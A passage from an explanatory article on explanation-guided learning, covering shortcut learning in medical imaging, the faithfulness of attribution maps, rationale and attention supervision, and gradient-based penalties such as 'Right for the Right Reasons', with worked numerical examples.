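# Training machine learning models to rely on evidence people can recognise

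## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Explanation-guided learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models to base their answers on evidence a person would recognise as relevant. This evidence may be the words in a film review that express the opinion, the patch of a scan that shows a tumour, or a sign named in a textbook. Related methods design the model itself to meet the same requirement. All these approaches address the problem that a model can answer correctly by relying on something irrelevant that happens to accompany the right answer, and then become less accurate when the two no longer occur together.

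The problem is nicknamed the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that performed in 1904 and seemed to do sums. Hans was watching his questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when he had tapped the right number of times. Rudin calls the problem "right for the wrong reasons" in *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, a set of lecture slides on medical imaging.

### Labels, losses and features

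A developer who wants a model to find pneumonia collects chest X-rays, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels come from people or from software that reads the radiologists' reports. The model is a mathematical function that turns the pixels of an X-ray into a probability of pneumonia, using many adjustable numbers called parameters.

A loss measures how far that probability is from the label. The usual loss for this kind of task is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each parameter increased, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

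A feature is any property of the input that the model computes and can use, such as a texture, an outline or the brightness of one corner. A modern neural network learns its features during training instead of having people specify them. The loss depends only on the model's predicted probability and the label, so it doesn't favour a medically sensible feature over a senseless one that predicts the label equally well.

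Developers check for one kind of failure by holding back some examples as a test set and measuring the model's accuracy on them. But they usually choose the test set at random, so its images come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three cues: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but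 no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted the label.

The network could not have learned from the training pictures that it was meant to use shape. The researchers could not have detected this failure with the ordinary test set, because all three rules pass it. They would need a shifted test, which uses data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, to tell the rules apart.

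A medical example with round numbers shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose half the patients have a disease and each X-ray contains two cues. The first, a lesion sign, matches the label in 85% of cases at every hospital. The second, a hospital tag in the corner of the film, matches the label in 95% of cases at the hospital that supplied the training data, perhaps because one ward uses its own tag. At other hospitals, the tag matches in 50% of cases. Suppose also that one model relies on the lesion sign and another on the tag, and that each model's confidence equals its cue's accuracy at the training hospital.

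| Cue the model follows | Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere | Loss at home | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion sign | 85% | 85% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Hospital tag | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.52 |

Only the loss in the home column affects training, and there the tag model's loss is less than half the sign model's. Elsewhere, the tag model is confidently wrong half the time, so its loss is more than twice the 0.69 that a model would get by answering "fifty-fifty" to every X-ray.

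A good model would use both cues, but adding the lesion changes little. If the two cues err independently, the best way to combine them is to add their log-odds, which are 2.94 for the tag and 1.73 for the lesion. Because the tag's log-odds are larger, the model follows the tag whenever the two disagree. The lesion affects only the stated probability for the side the tag favours, which is 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they disagree. The combined model therefore also scores 95% where it was trained and 50% elsewhere.

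The tag model scores higher on the home test set, so a developer who fixed the problem would see accuracy there drop from 95% to 85%. On these numbers, the fix would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 78% of patients came from the home hospital.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The best-known medical case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and the Indiana University network (3,807). The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

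They trained a standard image network on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images as an outside test. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The model reached 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

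The model scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined data, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined score could be that much higher than both only if telling the hospitals apart raised it substantially. Indeed, a trivial rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

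So far this shows only that the hospital was useful for predicting pneumonia and could be identified from the images. The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* rightly distinguishes between a spurious correlation in the data, hospital information that can be extracted from a model, and a shortcut that the model actually relies on. The pneumonia study's strongest evidence for reliance comes from a further experiment, in which the models relied more on the hospital when it was more predictive of the label. The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC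 rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The study has weaknesses. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so every figure for performance there has a wide margin of error, and the Mount Sinai labels counted a report as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Models trained on one hospital alone also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital. Comparing the engineered training sets avoids many of these problems, because the same labels and the same Indiana images were used for all of them.

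DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested reliance more directly. Many early COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. The researchers rebuilt such a model and swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also warned that some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's sex or position, may carry over between hospitals, so a model that depends on them can pass a test at a new hospital.

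*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier could still identify which of three collections a mammogram came from, with an AUC of 0.9998, after all the images had gone through identical preprocessing. When the researchers added abnormal cases from the two outside collections to a Canadian screening set, the AUC on Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. A shortcut is a likely explanation, because every added image was abnormal and the model could have used an image's source to predict abnormality. But the outside cases also showed more obvious disease than is usual in screening, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

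### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are true

Developers use attributions to look for shortcuts. An attribution is a score meant to measure how much one part of an input mattered to the output. The scores form an attribution map when laid over the image or text. Many papers call this a saliency map or heat map.

One source of such scores is the gradient with respect to the input. It uses the same calculus as training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels vary, so it measures how much the probability of pneumonia would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Another source is the attention weight. Many networks contain a layer that forms a weighted average over the parts of the input, and a weight of 0.6 on a word means that 60% of the average comes from the network's internal representation of that word. Both scores measure something real inside the model,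 but they may not show the reason for its prediction. For instance, a small gradient means that a slight change to a pixel would have little effect, but removing the whole object could still change the prediction a good deal.

A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the evidence for a label, such as the suspicious area a radiologist outlines on a scan or the phrase a reader underlines because it makes a review hostile. Comparing a model's attribution map with a rationale measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would point to. It does not measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

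Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that classifies texts and shows a heat map over the words with each answer. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet the highlighted words had no part in any answer. The maps on the correct answers are plausible but entirely unfaithful, and the system would still score well in a study that measured only how much users benefited.

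Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The common alternative is to change the input. In the lesion example, this means covering the lesion to see whether the decision changes, then doing the same with the tag. If the map highlights the lesion but only covering the tag changes the decision, the map is misleading.

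Erasure tests have problems too. They tend to assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. Different tests also produce different results for the same explanation, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

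### Where a developer can intervene

Even a perfectly faithful map describes a model without changing it. A map can show the developer of the tag model that its predictions depend entirely on the tag, but the model will still score 50% at the next hospital. In *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of explanation-guided learning, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) observe that most research on explainable AI has focused on how to generate explanations, with much less on how to change a model whose explanations turn out to be bad. A method can do well at explaining a finished model and fail at training one to use given evidence, or the reverse. A developer who wants to train a model this way can intervene in three places: the training data, the explanation and the structure of the model.

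Changing the training data can remove the correlation itself. If the developer collects X-rays in which the tag matches the label only half the time, relying on the tag no longer lowers the loss, and the lesion sign becomes the best cue available. The balanced training sets in the pneumonia study worked this way. But the developer has to know what to balance. Zech and colleagues had to look through images by hand to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours. Removing every trace of the hospital can also remove useful information, since hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), training that hid the hospital from the model reduced the hospital signal but did not reliably improve pneumonia detection at a new site.

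Intervening on the explanation requires rationales, which are experts' marks showing the relevant evidence. The developer adds an explanation penalty to the loss, a term that grows when the model's attributions disagree with the marks. The hospital tag can then stay in the training data, because the penalty discourages the model from relying on it. This works only to the extent that the attributions faithfully show what the model uses. If they don't, training may make the attributions match the marks while the model's decision still depends on the tag.

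A model's structure can also prevent it from using some evidence, or make it represent the rest in a form people can read. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used the position shortcut in their stars and moons example. Other designs make the model compare an input with stored pieces of known cases, or predict named concepts first and then use those to predict the label. Rudin argues for such designs over maps drawn after the fact. To show why, one of her slides presents attention maps for a single photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and another as evidence for "transverse flute". Jacovi and Goldberg think a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation. Researchers once considered attention interpretable by construction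 too, until experiments cast doubt on it.

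## Learning from words that people marked as evidence, from 2007

Rationales came into text classification as a way to save labour, because training a classifier took many labelled examples. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) noticed that a person who labels a film review as positive or negative already has to find reasons for the label. Marking those reasons in the review should take little extra time, and a model trained with the marks might need fewer reviews.

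The dataset contained 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The guidelines asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film, and gave "Don't go see this movie" as one example. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with between eight and nine phrases in a typical review.

### Deleting the marked words

The model was a support vector machine (SVM). It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words that a review contains, and a total above zero means "positive". Write w for the weights, x for the words in a review, and y for its label, which is +1 or −1. The total is then w·x, and an ordinary SVM looks for small weights that satisfy, for every training review,

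(w·x) y ≥ 1 − ξ

where ξ is the review's shortfall, which is never below zero and which training tries to keep small. Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement. They deleted one marked phrase from the review to make a contrast example, v, and required the model to be less sure of it:

(w·x − w·v) y ≥ μ(1 − ξ′)

Here μ sets how far the score should move, and ξ′ is the shortfall as a fraction of μ. Suppose a negative review scores −1.2, and −0.9 after "don't go see this movie" is deleted. If μ is 0.5, the change of 0.3 falls short by 0.2, so ξ′ is 0.4. Training can reduce ξ′ by giving the deleted words more negative weights.

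Because the review and its contrast example differ only in the deleted words, the requirement sets a minimum for the combined weight of those words. It does not limit the weights of other words, so an irrelevant word that predicts the label can still have a large weight, subject only to the SVM's general preference for small weights.

With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and accuracy was still 91.7% when only half the reviews had marks. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to about seven of the 200 test reviews. The test reviews also came from the same collection as the training set, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would have helped on reviews unlike those in the training set.

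For three of the four annotators timed, labelling and marking together took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. For the fourth, it took more than four times as long. A fair comparison is therefore between 800 marked reviews, which gave 89.3% accuracy, and 1,600 unmarked ones, which gave 88.5%. The difference is fewer than two test reviews, so I read it as a tie.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from human judgement. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that software-generated rationales helped as much as human ones.

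### Selecting words before predicting

An SVM trained on contrast examples still predicts from the whole review. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a model that predicts from a few selected words, and they trained it without any evidence marked by people.

The model consists of two neural networks. The first, the selector, reads the full text and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word dropped. The second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words and predicts the rating. The cost of a draw is

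(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The first term requires the selected words to be enough for a good prediction. The second keeps the selection short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. In a six-word sentence, the masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 both keep three words, but the first switches between 0 and 1 twice and the second does so five times. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they extracted rationales from reviews, so the penalty would be 7λ₁ for the phrase and 13λ₁ for the scattered words.

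Each word is either selected or not, so the computer can't get a gradient by changing the choice slightly. Instead, it samples a few masks for each text, calculates the loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make masks with lower loss more likely. The predictor learns from the same masks in the ordinary way.

The researchers tested this on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 reviews, people had noted which aspect each sentence described, and this gave a check on the selected words:

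| Aspect | Words selected | Selected words in the right sentences | Same, for an attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14% | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% |

These figures are high for a model that learned only from ratings, but the selections were probably precise partly because of how Lei and colleagues chose the data. The ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, because people who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too. Words about taste could therefore be used to predict the smell rating. For each aspect, the researchers picked 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the correlation was weaker.

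### How the selector can pass on the answer

Giving the classifier only the selected words doesn't ensure that those words were responsible for the classification, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The selector still reads the whole text, and training rewards any selection that leads the classifier to the right answer. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) nevertheless makes the usual argument for this design, that a classifier that uses only the rationale does ensure this.

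The selector could pass its answer to the predictor in code. For example, it could keep a word near the beginning of every positive review and a word near the end of every negative one, and the predictor could then go by position and ignore what the words mean. To test whether masks carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier scored 69.1% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% on news stories with four topics, where guessing gives 25%. For FRESH, a later design that trains the selector and the predictor separately, the scores were 54.2% and 35.4%.

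As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the code. Reviewers may simply tend to put praise and criticism in different places. But it does mean that nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using the code.

The other failure is harder to spot because the highlighted word looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed that the film was so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". A selector trained to imitate human highlights can use "Iran" to classify the review as negative and then output "disappointed". If it outputs that word only after classifying a review as negative, the word becomes a reliable signal for the predictor. The user sees a reasonable rationale,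 but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision.

The design often reduces accuracy as well. In figures collected by Jacovi and Goldberg, Lei and colleagues' method made about 22% more errors on two sets of film reviews than a comparable model that used the full text.

Their remedy reverses the order, so the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then has to find words that produce the same decision on their own. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision and that the selector can no longer influence it. However, the predictor can again use any word in the text, so the method describes the evidence better but no longer restricts it.

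### Training attention to match the marks

Developers who do have human rationales can apply them to a model's attention weights. Gao and colleagues give a general formula for explanation-guided learning that covers this case:

total loss = prediction loss + α × (disagreement with the human explanation) + β × (general requirements, such as brevity)

The constants α and β set the strength of each addition. In attention supervision, the middle term compares each word's attention weight with the human mask, usually by cross-entropy. (A similar penalty on input gradients, from 2017, has its own history.)

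Attention weights are an awkward fit for the mask because the weights over a text add up to 1, while a mask can contain many ones. If a person marks two words, the penalty is lowest when each has a weight of 0.5, and even then it is above zero. Training therefore pushes the model to spread its attention evenly over the marked words, even if one of them is enough to decide the answer.

A bigger worry is that attention may have little to do with the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the two were closely related, words with high attention should also be important on other measures, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

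They tested both mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 on long film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 on a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts. A simple network that handles each word separately reached about 0.65 on both. This difference may arise because a recurrent network's internal representation of one word already holds information about its neighbours, so a weight on that representation doesn't apply to that word alone.

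For the second test, they kept a trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They usually found some. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste", which looks like a good reason to call the review negative. Moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

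Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each review, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Finding other weights that give the same answer shows only that attention is one possible explanation among several. It would be surprising if there were no alternatives, since the average review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number.

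They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on finding diabetes in hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news stories. Altering attention can't reveal much on tasks like the news one, where it contributes so little.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model meant to match the original's predictions while using different attention. It managed this, though its attention maps differed less from the original's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each review separately. To compare the two models' attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set, frozen, to weight the words in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with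 equal weights, 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's, so the original weights did hold information about which words matter. On a second medical task, however, the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931).

I think Wiegreffe and Pinter make the stronger case about what attention can mean, but their adversarially trained model is a problem for attention supervision. It shows that training can change where a model attends while leaving its predictions nearly the same. So a developer who sees attention move onto the marked words still doesn't know whether the decision now depends on them. The dispute began with older models, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and considers it for language models that generate text.

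### Two deletion tests

A more direct check is an erasure test. ERASER, a benchmark for rationales that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two, which both measure how much the model's probability for a label drops when part of the text is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when the model is given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the drop when it is given everything except the rationale. If the rationale is what the model relies on, sufficiency should be near zero and comprehensiveness should be large.

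Take three invented models, all 90% confident that a review is negative, and a rationale consisting of the words "utterly tedious":

| Model relies on | Full text | Rationale only | Rest only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rationale | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Either the rationale or another cue | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Another cue | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

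Sufficiency alone would not separate the first two models. The second can do without the marked words entirely, and only comprehensiveness reveals it. (Some papers subtract the sufficiency difference from 1, so that a high score is good.)

Both tests give the model unusual input, which may cause part of any change in its output. "Utterly tedious" is not a full review, and a text with words removed is often ungrammatical. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that sufficiency is also a poor guide to which human rationales are most useful for training. They had expected rationales that were nearly sufficient by themselves to be the most useful, but sufficiency seemed instead to reflect how the remaining words interact with the marked ones.

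### Whether the marks help a model learn

In 2022, Hase and Bansal studied when explanations help a model learn. Kamp and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal found that highlighted words improved results on a retrieval task more than written explanations did, and that models which retrieve examples improved on an artificial task when the input included explanations. Kamp and colleagues still consider it an open question when rationales help.

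Their own experiments support this. They supervised the attention of four small language models on 14 text classification tasks, with three training runs for each model and task. Average scores improved on about half the tasks: six for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across runs on 83% of those tasks for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

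The most encouraging result came from testing models on new topics, which is close to a shifted test. The task was to decide whether a sentence contains an argument, but classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics instead. Attention supervision raised BERT's F1 score by 1% on familiar topics and by 14% on new ones, as one would hope if the marks had made the model rely less on that vocabulary. None of the other three models showed this pattern, and the experiment doesn't explain why BERT was different.

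Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained models to read pathology reports and identify which of 69 sites a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted at least one supporting phrase in every training report. The phrases averaged about 14 words, and the reports nearly 600. In preliminary trials, adding each phrase to the training set as a short extra example worked better than using the highlights to supervise attention, so the main study used the extra examples.

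| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus 96,679 further reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants accuracy should label more reports. The comparison matches the number of items, not the hours people spent on them, so it doesn't quite contradict the tie in the film-review study. But gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points from nearly 97,000 rationales are very small.

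Another of their experiments helps explain why. They deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reports and trained on what was left. The basic model then scored 88.1% on complete reports, compared with 88.5% when trained with the phrases included, and the model with phrase-level attention scored 90.0% either way. Although the specialists had marked good evidence, the models could learn almost everything they needed for the task from the rest of the reports, perhaps because the reports mention the site more than once.

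## Penalising reliance on the wrong input features, from 2017

Supervising attention can move attention weights onto the marked words without changing the model's decision. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised the input gradient instead. The method works for any model with gradients, whether its inputs are words, pixels or columns in a table.

Unlike a highlighted phrase, their marks show which features the model should ignore. The alternative, requiring large gradients on the relevant features, has two problems. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the boundary between two answers, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

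### The penalty term by term

Write pₖ for the probability the model gives to class k, and S for the sum of log pₖ over all the classes. Let Aⱼ be 1 if someone has marked input feature j as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. For one training example, the loss is

−log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σⱼ Aⱼ (∂S/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The term before λ₁ is the ordinary cross-entropy. The λ₁ term is the explanation penalty, which squares the slope of S with respect to each masked feature, so that positive and negative slopes both count, and adds up the results. The λ₂ term is weight decay, which favours small values of the model's parameters θ.

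λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such constants by checking accuracy on held-out data. If those data come from the same source as the training data, they contain the same shortcut, so the check favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. In most of their experiments this meant setting it to 1,000, and a value ten times larger or smaller made little difference. With a much larger value, the labels hardly affected training and the model did no better than guessing.

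A logistic regression with two features, a lesion sign with weight 1 and a hospital tag with weight 3, illustrates the penalty. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of disease, p. With two classes, S is log p + log(1 − p). As the score rises, log p rises at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p, so S changes at the rate 1 − 2p. Multiplying this rate by each weight gives a slope of 1 − 2p for the lesion sign and 3(1 − 2p) for the hospital tag.

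When p is 0.9, the slopes are −0.8 for the lesion sign and −2.4 for the tag. If the developer has masked the tag, this example adds a penalty of λ₁ × 2.4² = 5.76λ₁ to the loss. The penalty would be zero if the weights were 1 for the lesion sign and 0 for the tag, so training reduces the tag's weight.

When p is 0.5, however, 1 − 2p is zero and the penalty vanishes whatever the weights are. A model could depend on the tag alone and an X-ray with this probability would add nothing to the penalty. The penalty is local, meaning that it measures a slope at each training example and constrains the model only through the examples where that slope is large. Penalising the slope of p itself would only move the blind spot:

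| Predicted probability | Penalty on the tag, using S | Penalty on the tag, using p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 8.64 | 0.001 |

(Both columns are multiples of λ₁.) Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice.

### Decoy digits and other planted shortcuts

Their best-known test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade of grey depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. A small network scored 96% on ordinary digits. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers used a mask to mark the squares and penalised the network for relying on them, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

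They also built a table that combined measurements of iris flowers with records of breast tumours, so that both sets of columns predicted the label. Removing the iris columns from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. A model trained with a penalty for relying on those columns was almost equally accurate with or without them.

Another experiment tested how many examples need marks. In a set of tiny coloured images, either of two rules separated the classes perfectly, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Penalising the corners made the network learn the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the training set. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

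These are strong results, but the researchers had planted the shortcuts and knew exactly where they were. Hospital X-rays are harder because the shortcut isn't confined to one place. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital, so a model penalised only for relying on the metal token could still use the same shortcut through many other regions.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for when nobody has marked the evidence. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way and finds the features with the largest gradients in each example (typically at least 67% of the maximum). The developer then masks those features and trains a second model, which has to rely on other features. The developer trains a third model with both sets of masks, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert looks through the models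 and chooses one.

On the coloured images, this produced the corner rule, then the top-row rule, then noise. On the decoy digits, the second model matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although some later models went back to using the squares. On a set of online posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next. The procedure can't identify which model relies on the right features, and it may never produce one that does.

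### Measuring more than a local slope

A gradient can be zero even when a feature matters a great deal, a problem called saturation. Suppose a network passes the brightness of a hospital tag through a unit whose output is 0 below a brightness of 0.4, 1 above 0.6, and rises in a straight line between them. If every tag in the training set is either black (0) or white (1), the slope is zero for every training example, and so is the penalty, even though the unit's output distinguishes the two tags perfectly.

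Expected gradients, a method from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoids it by comparing the input x with another training example, x′. The attribution for feature i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to feature i at a random point between x′ and x)

over many choices of x′ and of the point. For a white tag compared with a black one, the slope is 5 for a fifth of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 1 and the attribution is 1. An older method that also follows such a line, integrated gradients, needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each attribution. Erion and colleagues found that one random choice per example is enough during training, because the errors average out over many steps.

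They also used penalties that need no marks, such as one that favours similar attributions for neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this penalty more than doubled accuracy when the test images were very noisy, but lowered it from 93% to 85% on clean ones. A smooth attribution map may still highlight irrelevant pixels, because a penalty of this kind contains no information about, for example, which part of an X-ray is the lesion.

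Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient in the penalty with contextual decomposition. This splits the network's output into the parts that come from a chosen group of features and from everything else, and carries both parts forward through each layer. The penalty grows as the chosen group's part moves away from a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group. Training on a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, whereas this method needs only the usual forward and backward passes. Rieger and colleagues say this saves a great deal of time and memory. Erion and colleagues reply that the comparison with expected gradients, their own method, relied on a faulty reimplementation, and that expected gradients is often faster.

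The main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Software found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. The results below are for test images without patches:

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, leaving out training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
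| Gradient penalty from 2017 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The new penalty did best, but simply leaving out the images with patches did almost as well. The comparison with the gradient penalty is also less conclusive than it looks, because memory limits forced the researchers to train the model with that penalty in small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

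Contextual decomposition has a clearer advantage when the shortcut overlaps with the evidence. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. A mask can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. They therefore penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour, but not of groups of pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. The gradient penalty left it at 0.2%, and expected gradients raised it to 10.0%. Random guessing would score 10%, so the network still relied heavily on colour.

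### Correcting explanations during training

A developer who applies these penalties in advance must already know the shortcut. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues instead had people find and correct shortcuts during training. The program selects an example and shows a person the model's prediction with an attribution map. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program then retrains the model and selects another example.

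The program can use the marks as masks for a gradient penalty. It can also make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but random values in the marked part. Counterexamples change the training data rather than the explanation, so they work even for models without gradients. On pictures of clothing with decoy squares, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. In this experiment, a program simulated the user and made perfect corrections.

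The plant disease study involved a real shortcut. The researchers photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, using a camera that records many wavelengths of light. A network told healthy samples from infected ones with 99% accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The network's attribution maps highlighted the agar gel around the leaf.

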